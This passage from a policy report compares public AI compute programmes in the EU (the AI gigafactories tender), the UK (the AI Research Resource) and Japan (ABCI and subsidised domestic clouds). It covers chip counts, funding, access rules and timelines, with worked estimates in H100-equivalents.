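| Minimum after phase 2 (H100e) | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| The same in GB300 chips | 29,600 | 39,500 | 237,000 |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Further EU money in phase 2 | up to €400 million | up to €800 million | up to €4 billion |
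| Minimum IT power after phase 2 | 120 MW | 150 MW | 930 MW |

Press reports often describe a gigafactory as a site with 100,000 of the latest chips. If those were GB300s, the site would have 253,000 H100e, two and a half times the actual minimum for a large site. A large site might need only 7,700 to 12,500 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to reach that minimum. EuroHPC JU will compare chips by benchmark results instead of peak speeds, so its counts could differ.

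The power requirement suggests larger sites than the chip requirement does. If the 150 megawatts cover only IT equipment, they can support about 165,000 H100e of GB300 chips. If they also cover cooling, which EuroHPC JU's definition of IT load leaves open, they can support 120,000 to 140,000. The Commission's cost estimate of at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site also suggests a larger site, because it would pay for 120 to 150 megawatts at Epoch AI's cost per gigawatt. If all seven winners met the power minimum with GB300 chips, the total would be between 0.74 and 1.02 million H100e instead of 600,000. However, bidders can ask to install less power if they justify it, and a larger site does not raise the cap on EU money.

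The minimum will also become less demanding, because JUPITER entered service in 2025. The 600,000 H100e would be about 1.2% of the world's AI compute in late 2026. If world capacity kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the share would fall below 0.2% by the end of 2028. However, EuroHPC JU awards points for newer and faster chips, which should encourage bidders to exceed the minimum. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in November that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which pushed bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

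A bidder can split a gigafactory among several locations, even in different countries, but one location must have at least 75,000 H100e after phase 2. Dispersal could hamper very large training runs in the UAE, but it would be less of a problem in the EU because every gigafactory would have one site able to train a large model. Chips at other sites could be used to answer users' requests or run smaller experiments.

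### Buying time on someone else's chips

The winning consortia will finance, build and own the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU and the participating countries will then buy computing time for five years from the day each site opens. EuroHPC JU had considered contributing directly to the cost of the computing equipment, but the final tender provides only for buying computing time. The consortia therefore bear the initial cost and the risk of delay. EuroHPC JU expects the guaranteed income to reduce the risk for private investors.

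The EU can pay at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. With an equal national contribution, public funding is normally limited to 34%. The amounts announced at the launch will therefore be hard to reach. For the EU to pay its full €5 billion, the seven consortia would have to spend about €29 billion on computing equipment. The Commission expects the programme to mobilise €30 billion in total, including the cost of buildings.

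Thirty-four per cent of the cost does not mean 34% of the computing time. Take a large site with the phase 1 minimum of 40,000 H100e. At Epoch AI's prices, its servers and networks would cost about €820 million, so the EU and national governments could pay up to €280 million over five years, or about $64 million a year. Long contracts cost about $1.74 per H100e-hour in 2026, after the rise in rental prices since 2025. On that basis:

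public share = $64 million ÷ ($1.74 × 8,760 hours × 40,000 H100e) ≈ 10%

The share would be 34% if the consortium charged only for the computing equipment, and about 23% if it also charged for the building at cost. EuroHPC JU expects generous discounts, and said in guidance before the call that payments spread over time would include a factor for the cost of capital. Both would raise the share above 10%, but the public is also buying managed services, which cost more than chips alone. Across all seven sites, a share of 10% to 34% would give public users 22,000 to 75,000 H100e in phase 1 and 60,000 to 204,000 after phase 2.

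Not all of that time will suit AI research. EuroHPC JU plans to spend half of its time at medium-sized sites and 40% at large ones on finished models and other ready-made AI services, mainly for public administrations and small firms. The rest would go to chips and managed tools for training and adapting models. For exceptionally heavy work, such as training a large model, a consortium must give public users one undivided block of chips, but only on a "best-efforts" basis. A research group could therefore have to wait if commercial customers had already booked the machine.

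Researchers, public authorities and companies can use the public share, and each government decides how to allocate its part. Countries without a gigafactory can also buy computing time. The consortium sells the remaining capacity to other customers, who can be from outside Europe. A company or public body under EU control must lead each consortium. A public governance body must approve major changes of ownership and any access for foreign customers that raises security concerns. These powers are closer to a regulator's than an owner's, since they do not let a government take over chips for a national project.

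### Deadlines and likely bidders

EuroHPC JU set November 12, 2026 as the deadline for both lots. In October it moved the date to December 3 after no bids had arrived, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On November 5 it extended Lot 1 to February 4, 2027, to give governments time to complete their budget procedures and commit their share of the money, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Virkkunen linked this extension to the smaller gigafactories, which had drawn in countries that needed parliamentary approval for the spending.

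On November 25, EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the large sites from December 3 to December 30, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the extension was meant to give bidders more time to prepare.

No consortium was publicly known to have a valid bid in place at the end of November. When EuroHPC JU extended Lot 1, it also cancelled every draft and submitted tender for technical reasons and asked bidders to start again. Several groups have announced plans or are considering them:

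- Spain's government, the Catalan government, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and the AI company Multiverse Computing plan to bid for a large site.
- Portugal's state development bank is preparing a bid for a large site, while the government discusses a joint bid with Spain. The government has promised a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, which should be ample for 150 megawatts of IT power.
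- Nokia, the telecoms company Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and Skeleton, an Estonian maker of power systems, have formed AI Gigafactory Northern. Nokia's *European technology leaders form AI Gigafactory Northern consortium* (2026) names sites in Finland, Estonia and Latvia, with one in Sweden still to be chosen.
- The French telecoms companies Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium called AION.
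- České Radiokomunikace, a Czech telecoms company, wants to build a gigafactory near Prague.

TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a joint bid but has doubts about the economics, and links Vodafone to a possible bid with the German builder Hochtief. e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* reports that the company's data centre for the Czech project is already under construction and will operate even if the bid fails. EU money might make such a site larger or more useful to public researchers, but the site would exist without it.

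The French state is also investing in a commercial campus outside the call, through its public investment bank, Bpifrance. In May 2025, Bpifrance joined Abu Dhabi's MGX, Nvidia and the French AI developer Mistral AI in a plan for a 1.4-gigawatt campus near Paris, due to open in 2028. If the power figure covers the whole site, the campus could hold 1.1 to 1.3 million H100e when filled with GB300 chips. That is about twice the minimum for all seven gigafactories, but Bpifrance's investment does not in itself give French researchers access to any of the chips.

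### Dependence on American companies

The main political argument for the gigafactories is that Europe relies too much on foreign technology, but the chips in them will almost certainly be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies. In November 2026, Virkkunen told Politico that Europe depended heavily on a few American chip companies and needed to develop its own capacity to design and make advanced chips. She also said the United States had traditionally been the EU's closest partner in security and technology.

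The Commission hopes that large, predictable orders will encourage European chip designers, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to introduce European chips by phase 2 and expects European-controlled software to be running within four years of a site's opening. But the chips are optional, and bidders who want points for the fastest hardware have good reason to choose Nvidia or AMD.

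Reliance on American cloud companies is more contentious because the EU could limit it through the tender. In March 2026, the European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 AI companies, wrote to EuroHPC JU's governing board, asking it to exclude any consortium in which foreign hyperscalers had a dominant position and to reserve computing capacity for European users (*Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process*, 2026). The forum argued that Europe would otherwise spend billions reinforcing the dependence it wanted to escape.

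EuroHPC JU largely met the first request by requiring a European-controlled leader, but it only partly adopted the second. Hyperscalers can be anchor customers, and the services they sell from a gigafactory need not meet the sovereignty conditions that apply to the rest of the site. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) argues that the companies with enough demand to make a gigafactory profitable will probably include those whose dominance the programme is supposed to reduce. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already lease much of the new data centre space in Europe, because their long contracts help developers recover their investment quickly.

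EuroHPC JU responds that large foreign customers can make the sites viable at the start, while consortia gradually attract more European users. Bidders must present a plan with deadlines for this change and screen every user, including the hyperscalers' own customers. Screening can keep out users who pose a security risk, but it doesn't guarantee that European companies will get the capacity. If a hyperscaler signs a long contract for most of a site, the publicly purchased capacity may be the only large share that European researchers can count on.

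### Demand and money

Bidders doubt that enough Europeans will rent the remaining capacity. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report from the Reporter portal, based on three participants in the process, that very few companies want to rent compute to train their own models. These anonymous bidders are not neutral sources because they would benefit from better terms, but Deutsche Telekom's hesitation is consistent with their doubts.

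Virkkunen has cited the strong early response as evidence of interest. The Commission expected four or five proposals in 2025 and received 77, covering 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). But these expressions of interest do not commit companies to spending billions, and they measure interest in building data centres rather than in renting them. The absence of bids in October is weak evidence of a lack of interest, because bidders often submit close to a deadline. The letters of intent and customer contracts that bidders must include will be a better test of demand.

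The same participants objected that public money covers only the AI chips, without networks or software. EuroHPC JU's earlier guidance also counted networks, storage, software and cooling for the computing equipment, but it excluded the building and general utilities. The consortium must pay for electricity and staff itself. The bidders' underlying complaint is therefore sound, because public money will cover much less than 34% of a gigafactory's full cost.

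They also complained about a requirement to divide compute equally between training and inference, when current demand is closer to 30% training and 70% inference. For medium-sized sites, the tender divides the time that public bodies buy equally between managed development tools and ready-made services. Users can also run finished models with the managed tools, so the rule leaves more room for inference than they implied.

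Even if fully funded, the programme would be small by the industry's standards. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026) puts large American technology companies' planned data-centre spending for 2026 at more than $600 billion. That is about twenty times the EU's package, which consortia would spend over several years.

### When the sites could open

The Commission once planned to choose the sites by the end of 2025. EuroHPC JU later aimed to open the call in February 2026, but opened it in July. On November 9, before the deadline for large sites moved again, Virkkunen called the delay "very regrettable", though she said governments had asked for it so they could arrange finance and contracts for projects worth billions. The European AI Forum had warned in March that many countries had already adopted their 2026 budgets. It added that governments hoping to use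 the EU's pandemic recovery fund had to contract the money by June, which turned out to be a month before the call opened.

When the call opened, the Commission was aiming for operation by mid-2028, according to *7 „gigafabrici” de AI de ultimă generație* (Stan, 2026). EuroHPC JU still expects to choose winners in early 2027, and each consortium must open its first phase within 18 months of signing its contract. A consortium that signed in spring 2027 would have to open by autumn 2028. In November 2026 Virkkunen was more cautious, hoping that projects could start within a year. If a contract were signed at the end of that period, the first phase might not open until spring 2029.

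The gigafactories would reach their full 75,000 or 100,000 H100e in phase 2. Once the EU has the money for that phase, consortia have up to 12 months to install the remaining chips. If governments agree the next budget on time and EuroHPC JU signs the new contracts soon after the first sites open, the full-size gigafactories could be running in 2029 or 2030.

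## The United Kingdom: the AI Research Resource

The United Kingdom gives researchers and companies free time on public supercomputers through the AI Research Resource (AIRR), much as the EU does through its AI factories. AIRR opened in July 2025 with two machines, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. The government pays for the machines and the universities run them. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funding agency, and the government's science department jointly choose the users.

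### What is running

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in April 2026 and Dawn had about 1,024 Intel chips. Neither number had changed since July 2025. Isambard-AI's GH200s count as about one H100-equivalent (H100e) each, and Dawn's Max 1550s are rated at roughly four-fifths of an H100's 8-bit speed, so the two machines together had about 6,300 H100e.

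In January 2026, the UK government promised £36 million to increase AIRR's capacity at Cambridge sixfold by spring (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The new machine, Zenith, uses AMD's MI355X chips. The University of Cambridge officially launched Zenith in June, but its *Zenith Quick Start Guide* gives August as the start of early access, a few months after the spring target.

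Zenith's size is less clear. Its full specifications were undisclosed at launch, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*. The best clue is an unnamed MI355X system at Cambridge with 156,672 cores, which appeared in the June 2026 TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. Each Zenith server has 128 CPU cores and eight GPUs, and each GPU has 256 compute units, which TOP500 counts as cores. That makes 2,176 cores per server, so the system would have 72 servers and 576 GPUs, or about 1,460 H100e.

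This assumes that the unnamed system is Zenith. TOP500 gives the same core count and benchmark result for Sunrise, a separate machine for fusion research at Culham, near Oxford. The suppliers may have built two identical machines, or submitted one measurement for both. The £36 million budget fits a machine of about this size. It is about $48 million, enough for about 850 chips with servers and networks at the prices Epoch AI gives.

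With 576 new GPUs, Cambridge would have 2.7 times Dawn's capacity in H100e. Reaching six times would take about 1,700 new GPUs. The government's sixfold figure may come from comparing the chips in a number format that gives the newer ones a larger advantage, such as 4-bit. AIRR users will not get all of Zenith's capacity, because a separate programme for general scientific computing shares the cost.

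| Machine | Stage in November 2026 | AI chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | Operating | 5,448 Nvidia GH200 | about 5,400 |
| Dawn, Cambridge | Operating | 1,024 Intel Max 1550 | about 850 |
| Zenith, Cambridge | Operating, early access | probably 576 AMD MI355X | about 1,460 |
| Rest of the AIRR expansion | Announced, due by 2030 | Not named | about 100,000, if it meets the goal |
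| Edinburgh supercomputer | Announced, due in 2030 | Not named | Not calculable |

### The twentyfold goal

The government wants AIRR to be at least twenty times larger by 2030. Computer Weekly's *UK government plans to ramp up sovereign computer capacity* gives the goal as 420 exaflops, which is twenty times the 21 exaflops of Isambard-AI. Dividing 21 exaflops by 5,448 chips gives 3.9 petaflops per chip, twice the H100's dense 8-bit speed, so the figure must assume sparsity. The goal in chips of the same class is:

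420 exaflops ÷ 21 exaflops × 5,448 chips ≈ 109,000 chips

The goal is equivalent to about 109,000 H100e. Meeting it would take about 43,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and roughly 100 megawatts of IT power, compared with 5 megawatts at the Bristol facility.

The government has committed up to £2 billion to public compute until 2030. This includes over £1 billion to expand AIRR and up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. Most of the AIRR money has not yet produced any machines. The January announcement named Cambridge as the site of one expansion but gave no site, supplier or chip count for the rest.

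The £1 billion (about $1.3 billion) may be too little at today's prices. After Zenith, AIRR needs about 101,000 more H100e, and the servers and networks to supply that with GB300s would cost about $2.3 billion. The money would cover this if the price per H100e fell by two-fifths, but nothing would be left for buildings, electricity or staff. Such a fall is plausible by 2029, since the price fell by about a third between the H100 and the B300. The government could also reach 420 exaflops on paper by switching to the 4-bit ratings that manufacturers now prefer. Then 27,500 GB300s would be enough, and AIRR would have only 70,000 H100e.

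Ministers list the Edinburgh supercomputer separately from the AIRR expansion, so it probably does not count towards the goal. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *UK commits £1.3bn to AI hardware, skills, and justice reform* that a new £1.1 billion hardware plan included a £750 million national supercomputer due in 2030. The £750 million matches the earlier promise for Edinburgh, so the government had probably already announced about two-thirds of the plan's funding.

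### Private sites

Stargate UK is a private project, although ministers promoted it alongside their own programme. OpenAI, Nvidia and the British cloud company Nscale announced it in September 2025, with up to 8,000 Nvidia GPUs planned for early 2026 and possibly 31,000 later. Microsoft and Nscale announced another site, with about 23,000 GPUs, at Loughton in Essex. If the first 8,000 were GB300s, Stargate UK would have about 20,000 H100e, more than twice AIRR's current capacity. These figures are plans, so both projects count here as announced. Neither project gives UKRI any chips to allocate.

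### How researchers and companies get time

AIRR users do not pay for computing time. They apply through an online portal, and their projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it. The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* describes three basic access routes, and the government has added larger calls for science and for start-ups. The last column of the table converts each limit into a number of chips running continuously for the grant period.

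| Route | For whom | GPU-hours per project | Chips running continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and tests | up to 10,000 in 3 months | 5 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | up to 20,000 in 3 months | 9 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Research teams and firms | 50,000–150,000 in 6 months | 11–34 |
| AI for Science call (closed December 2025) | Researchers, charities and firms in priority fields | 200,000–1 million | 23–114 over a year |
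| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Researchers and AI developers | 50,000–1.4 million in 6 or 12 months | up to 320 over 6 months |
| Sovereign AI (round closed) | Selected start-ups | up to 1 million | 114 over a year |

The AI for Science call, described in the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025), relied on panels of independent experts. Under the later open access call, set out in the UK government's *AI open access call*, applicants must each review up to five proposals from a separate pool, so that the scores they give cannot affect their own ranking. UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Those in the top tier have priority, and a partly random draw helps to allocate the remaining hours. UKRI does not have to find outside reviewers, and the draw allows for the fact that reviewers cannot rank similar proposals precisely.

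The call had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, about a sixth of the 47.7 million that Isambard-AI could supply in a year if every chip ran without a break. Companies must pay part of their project's cost themselves. For a small firm, the value of the free computing time can cover at most 70% of the cost of an industrial research project, and at most 45% if the project is closer to a finished product. The government can pause anyone's access to make room for urgent national needs, a power that EU member states will not have over the gigafactories.

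### A million GPU-hours

The Sovereign AI Unit is a £500 million state fund that buys shares in British AI start-ups and offers some of them time on AIRR. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, its first equity investment was in Callosum, which makes software for AI infrastructure, and six other start-ups received computing time. They include Prima Mente, which applies AI to biology, and Cosine, which makes a coding assistant. In November 2026, the fund backed Potential Sciences, which uses AI to design medicines, with money and compute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI puts cash and compute behind UK startup* (2026).

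Each start-up can get up to one million GPU-hours, enough to use all 5,448 chips for 184 hours (under eight days) or 114 chips for a year. Use spread over the year is more realistic, because the government sets usage quotas in its open access call and is unlikely to reserve the whole machine for one company for a week.

A million hours on these chips would cost about $1.7 million at 2026 prices for long rental contracts. A small company would probably pay more, since cloud providers reserve their best prices for large customers. The grant is a substantial subsidy for a start-up that has raised only a few million pounds.

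It is a modest amount for training a large model, less than half of what the final run of the Emirati model Falcon 180B took. A start-up also needs some of its hours for experiments. If it spent between a tenth and a quarter of them on the final run, the same share that the three companies in Denain and Wu's study spent of their money, that run would get 100,000 to 250,000 GPU-hours. This is enough to train a specialised model in biology or chemistry, or to adapt an existing language model to new tasks.

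### Criticism of scale and pace

Demand is much greater than supply. Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) reported over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need about 17 months to provide that much, even with no other users. Because the time is free, some applicants may have asked for more than they would buy at market prices. Even if only a quarter of the requested hours were justified, they would take up about a third of the machine for a year.

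The government responded in June 2026 by doubling the compute available to start-ups that the fund supports, but it did not publish the total in GPU-hours. AIRR had no new chips in service then, since Zenith did not open to users until August, so the extra hours had to come from idle time or from other users.

A columnist argued in TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* that too much of the £2 billion goes into a few national supercomputers, which take years to plan and connect to the grid. The columnist wants the government to also buy time on idle GPUs in universities, companies and regional data centres, linked into one network. The columnist works for io.net, which sells access to pooled GPUs. Pooling could add capacity quickly for inference and small experiments. It would help much less with the columnist's example of a company that needs 500 GPUs for eight weeks,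 if those GPUs had to train one model together. That job would take 672,000 GPU-hours, which is within the Sovereign AI limit, so the company could use AIRR if it won a grant in time.

In *Budget Bytes*, the trade association techUK welcomed the autumn 2026 Budget but called the new funding for Sovereign AI modest by global standards. The package gave £60 million to the fund and £80 million to a scheme through which the government buys AI research and development from British companies. More than half of the package's total of over £700 million went to AI security, and none of the items techUK listed pays for new AIRR machines. According to Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, one of the procurement scheme's challenges is to find ways to make public compute more efficient, which could get slightly more work out of the existing chips.

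To grow twentyfold in five years, AIRR must grow 1.8-fold a year, which is slower than world capacity grew in the year to autumn 2026 (2.6-fold). If both grew at these rates for five years, AIRR would meet its goal but have only a sixth of its 2025 share of the world's compute. So far it is behind the pace its goal requires, having grown by about a quarter in the sixteen months after launch. However, public purchases come in large steps, and a government that buys in 2028 will get much faster chips for its money than one that buys now.

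Ministers answer such criticism by pointing to the commitments for 2030, and the speed at which Isambard-AI was built gives them some support. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* reports that the project went from concept to operation in under two years, helped by a modular design. Supercomputers of this scale usually take three to five years from funding to deployment. At the usual pace, the government would have to fund specific machines by the end of 2027 to have them running by the end of 2030. At Bristol's pace it could wait until the end of 2028, but a site with twenty times the power of Isambard-AI's would also need a large enough grid connection.

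## Japan: ABCI and subsidised domestic clouds

Like the UK, Japan has a public AI supercomputer, the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), but Japan charges for computing time. A state research body, the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), owns and runs ABCI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) also pays part of the cost when private companies buy AI chips to rent out. ABCI has about 6,100 H100-equivalents (H100e), and METI expects the subsidised clouds to have about ten times as many by March 2028.

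### ABCI 3.0

AIST opened the first ABCI in August 2018 in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. The third version, ABCI 3.0, opened on January 20, 2025, according to ABCI's launch notice (2024). *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024) describes 766 servers with eight Nvidia H200s each, a total of 6,128 chips (6,128 H100e). The 2026 edition of the ABCI user guide gives the same chip count, and the headlines in ABCI's *What's New* (2026) included no upgrade or successor in November.

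The network allows any half of the servers to exchange data with the other half at full speed, so a single training job could use the whole machine. Each chip has a link of 200 gigabits per second, a quarter of what a GB300 gets. The data centre has 6 megawatts of electrical capacity, enough for only about 4,800 to 6,600 H100e of GB300s, so a much larger successor would need either more power or far more efficient chips.

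### Who can use it, and at what price

ABCI users buy points and spend them on computing time. In early 2025 a point cost 220 yen, according to an archived ABCI price list. An eight-chip server cost 7.5 points an hour on demand or 270 points a day if reserved. That is 206 yen per chip-hour on demand and 309 yen reserved, or about $1.40 and $2.10 at 150 yen to the dollar. These are close to commercial prices.

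Everyone paid those rates until the end of March 2025, when AIST split its users into two groups. The cheaper rate now goes to advanced AI work that qualifies as *Development Acceleration Use*. Users must publish a summary of their project and a yearly report on the results. They must also be a university, public body or non-profit organisation in Japan, or be working on a project with public research funding. Small companies used to qualify by size alone, but AIST abolished that rule in April 2025, so a start-up without public research funding now pays the full price.

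### Large blocks for Japanese models

ABCI normally limits how many servers one job can use, which rules out large training runs. In 2024, AIST lifted the limit for selected projects on an older part of the system, which had 960 A100s. The table lists the projects accepted under ABCI's *Large Generative AI Development Support Program*, with their computing time converted to H100-hours.

| Organisation | Project | A100s | Days | H100-hours |
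|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIST | Japanese language model | 288 | 140 | 310,000 |
| National Institute of Information and Communications Technology | Japanese training data and settings | 256 | 100 | 197,000 |
| ELYZA, an AI company | Japanese language model | 320 | 70 | 172,000 |
| AIST | Speech and audio model | 160 | 70 | 86,000 |
| AIST | Image generation model | 320 | 21 | 52,000 |
| RIKEN, a national research institute | Models for science | 16 | 140 | 17,000 |

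These users also paid for their computing time. At 220 yen a point, ELYZA's block cost about 133 million yen ($890,000), and public institutions got a one-third discount.

AIST's language project used continual pre-training, in which developers train an existing model further on new text. AIST and the Tokyo Institute of Technology used the same method to build Swallow, a family of Japanese models, on ABCI. According to the OECD's policy database, Swallow achieved superior results on Japanese tasks. The method needs much less compute than training from scratch because the original developer has already done most of the training, but it leaves the Japanese model dependent on a foreign company's decision to release its model. Takano and colleagues also list PLaMo, from the Tokyo company Preferred Networks, among the models built with ABCI.

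In January 2026, AIST announced larger blocks on the new machine. Under ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026), a developer of advanced general-purpose models could reserve at least 32 servers, or 256 H200s, for 90 days or more at a 15% discount. The smallest block provides 553,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the largest in the 2024 table, and would cost 145 million yen, or about $970,000, if a point still cost 220 yen. Users would get no compensation if AIST capped the machine's power to keep it stable.

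### Two years of excess demand

ABCI 3.0 filled up within months. In August 2025, ABCI restricted sales of points because demand, mainly from the public sector, had far exceeded projections (ABCI, 2025). New groups could buy at most 2,000 points, enough to reserve one server for a week. All sales closed on September 30, halfway through the fiscal year, and ABCI suggested that developers use domestic commercial clouds instead (ABCI, 2025). In October, AIST changed the limit on reserved servers to spread the remaining capacity more widely.

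Access was limited again in fiscal 2026. Service began on April 30, with existing users admitted first and a cap on points, according to ABCI (2026). New groups could apply from June 30, and sales ended on October 30. The shortage matters most for model developers, who cannot plan a training run of several months if ABCI may stop selling time in the autumn.

### Subsidies for private clouds

AIST could refer developers to domestic clouds partly because METI had been paying to build them. Under the Economic Security Promotion Act, Japan treats cloud services as critical products because they handle information that the government wants to keep under national control. In April 2024, METI approved grants totalling up to 72.5 billion yen ($480 million) for five projects, according to the OECD's policy database.

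| Recipient | Maximum grant (billion yen) |
|---|---|
| Sakura Internet | 50.1 |
| KDDI, a telecoms company | 10.24 |
| Highreso and Highreso Kagawa | 7.70 |
| RUTILEA and AI Fukushima | 2.56 |
| GMO Internet Group | 1.93 |

Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023) records that Sakura, a web-hosting and cloud company, had already received a grant of up to 6.8 billion yen in June 2023. Sakura said it would invest about 13 billion yen in some 2,000 H100s, so the grant covered about half. Its 2024 plan was to invest about 100 billion yen and reach a total of 18.9 exaflops by the end of 2027. The 50.1 billion yen grant again covers about half of the investment.

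SoftBank, which is also a partner in Stargate UAE, received separate approval in May 2024 for a subsidy of up to about 42.1 billion yen. In July 2025 it finished installing a cluster of more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or at least 10,000 H100e, making it larger than ABCI 3.0.

The grants cover servers, installation, maintenance and some of the labour needed to run the service, according to guidance from METI. Companies can't claim for equipment they ordered before METI approved their plan. The other main conditions concern size, price and use:

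- A plan for capacity opening by September 2025 had to provide at least 0.75 exaflops, or about 760 H100e. Plans for later capacity must reach 7.5 exaflops, or about 7,600 H100e, by March 2028 and stay above that level during the project.
- On its application form, METI required companies to show that their service would attract at least 100 users and cost less than comparable services.
- METI gave higher scores to plans that offered more compute, for longer, to developers of Japanese AI models.

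The last condition does not require companies to rent out all their chips. METI's sample answer on the form splits the capacity equally between cloud customers and the company's own language model. A company such as SoftBank, which develops models through a subsidiary, can therefore satisfy the ministry partly by using the chips itself. The Japanese state reserves no computing time for researchers, whereas EuroHPC JU plans to do so at the gigafactories. Japan relies on the 100-user minimum and lower prices to spread access.

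### Paying developers as well

METI also subsidises the developers who rent chips, through the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which began in February 2024. In the first round, according to METI, a company could get up to 60 servers, each with eight H100s, for about three months. That is roughly a million GPU-hours, about the same as the largest grant to a start-up from the UK's Sovereign AI Unit.

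METI official Akimoto (2025), in *生成AIの開発力強化に向けて*, reported that GENIAC had supported 53 projects over three rounds. In the later rounds the state paid two-thirds of computing costs for small firms and half for large ones. One project trained a 100-billion-parameter model from scratch, which METI says outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. GENIAC has since moved towards specialised models, for example for self-driving cars, drug discovery and customer service.

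The first round ran on Microsoft's and Google's clouds, although METI wants domestic compute partly to reduce Japan's deficit in digital services, which reached 6.7 trillion yen in 2024. Later rounds let developers choose any provider, including the subsidised domestic clouds. Much of the money spent on domestic clouds still goes abroad, because they buy Nvidia's chips.

### The two routes compared

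The subsidised clouds had 9.8 exaflops at the end of March 2025, according to Akimoto, and METI expected about 60 by March 2028. METI measures capacity at 16-bit precision, so one exaflop equals about 1,010 H100e. The clouds had 1.6 times the capacity of ABCI 3.0 two months after it opened, and they would have ten times its capacity if every company met its plan.

| Capacity | Stage | H100e | Owner |
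|---|---|---|---|
| ABCI 3.0 | Operating | about 6,100 | AIST |
| RIKYU and ROQUO | Operating since July 2026 | 5,200–5,400 | RIKEN |
| Subsidised clouds, March 2025 | Operating | about 9,900 | Private companies |
| Subsidised clouds, March 2028 | Partly operating, the rest under construction or announced | about 60,600 | Private companies |
| FugakuNEXT | Announced, due around 2030 | perhaps 150,000–300,000 | RIKEN |

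RIKEN's two new machines nearly double the public total. RIKYU has 400 servers and ROQUO has 135, with four Blackwell chips in each server, according to ServerNews. RIKYU is for scientific AI, including open models, while RIKEN designed ROQUO to work with quantum computers. RIKYU's advertised 8-bit speed of 15.5 exaflops is nearly twice the combined dense rating of its chips, so it must assume sparsity.

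AIST can direct ABCI towards national projects, but the subsidised cloud companies decide who rents their chips, within METI's conditions. Subsidies add capacity at a lower cost to the state because private investors pay about half, but METI's conditions cannot guarantee a research group a large block of chips when commercial customers want them.

### How long a large training run would take

A worked example gives a sense of ABCI 3.0's size. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2025 are around 5 × 10²⁶. The time depends on the machine's peak speed and on how much of it the run achieves, here assumed to be 35%:

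time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak 16-bit speed per chip × 0.35)

Each H200 has a peak of 0.99 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16 bits, so the 6,128 chips reach 6.06 exaflops. NVIDIA's *Japan Enhances AI Sovereignty With Advanced ABCI 3.0 Supercomputer* gives 6 exaflops without sparsity. Takano and colleagues give 6.22, probably because they include the servers' central processors. Using the GPUs alone:

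2 × 10²⁵ ÷ (6,128 × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 9.4 million seconds ≈ 109 days

The larger run needs 25 times as many operations and would take about seven and a half years. The table shows the same calculation for other Japanese systems.

| System | Peak 16-bit exaflops | GPT-4-sized run | Run of 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest block in ABCI's 2026 programme (256 chips) | 0.25 | 7 years | 179 years |
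| ABCI 3.0, whole machine | 6.06 | 109 days | 7.5 years |
| SoftBank's Blackwell cluster | about 10 | 66 days | 4.5 years |
| All subsidised clouds, March 2028 | 60 | 11 days | 9 months |

The last row is hypothetical, because the chips belong to different companies at different sites. Training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve all these times if the chips achieved the same share of their peak speed. But the estimates leave out failed runs and the experiments that precede a final run. If the final run took a tenth of the total compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI's spending, developing a model of GPT-4's size would occupy all of ABCI 3.0 for about three years. Modern methods may reach GPT-4's quality with far fewer operations, so the 109 days are a better measure of the machine's size than of what a Japanese team could build with it.

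### Budgets and FugakuNEXT

The government has created a framework for more than 10 trillion yen ($67 billion) of public support for AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2030. Akimoto divides this into about 6 trillion yen for grants and commissioned work and at least 4 trillion for investments and loan guarantees. The money also supports mass production of next-generation chips, so the total can't be converted into an amount of compute for AI developers.

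Electricity may limit new clouds more than money does. Grid connections in Japan can take over ten years, partly because utilities extend the network only when a customer applies. METI wants to group data centres in selected regions and build power lines there in advance. In November 2025 it was still collecting proposals from local governments.

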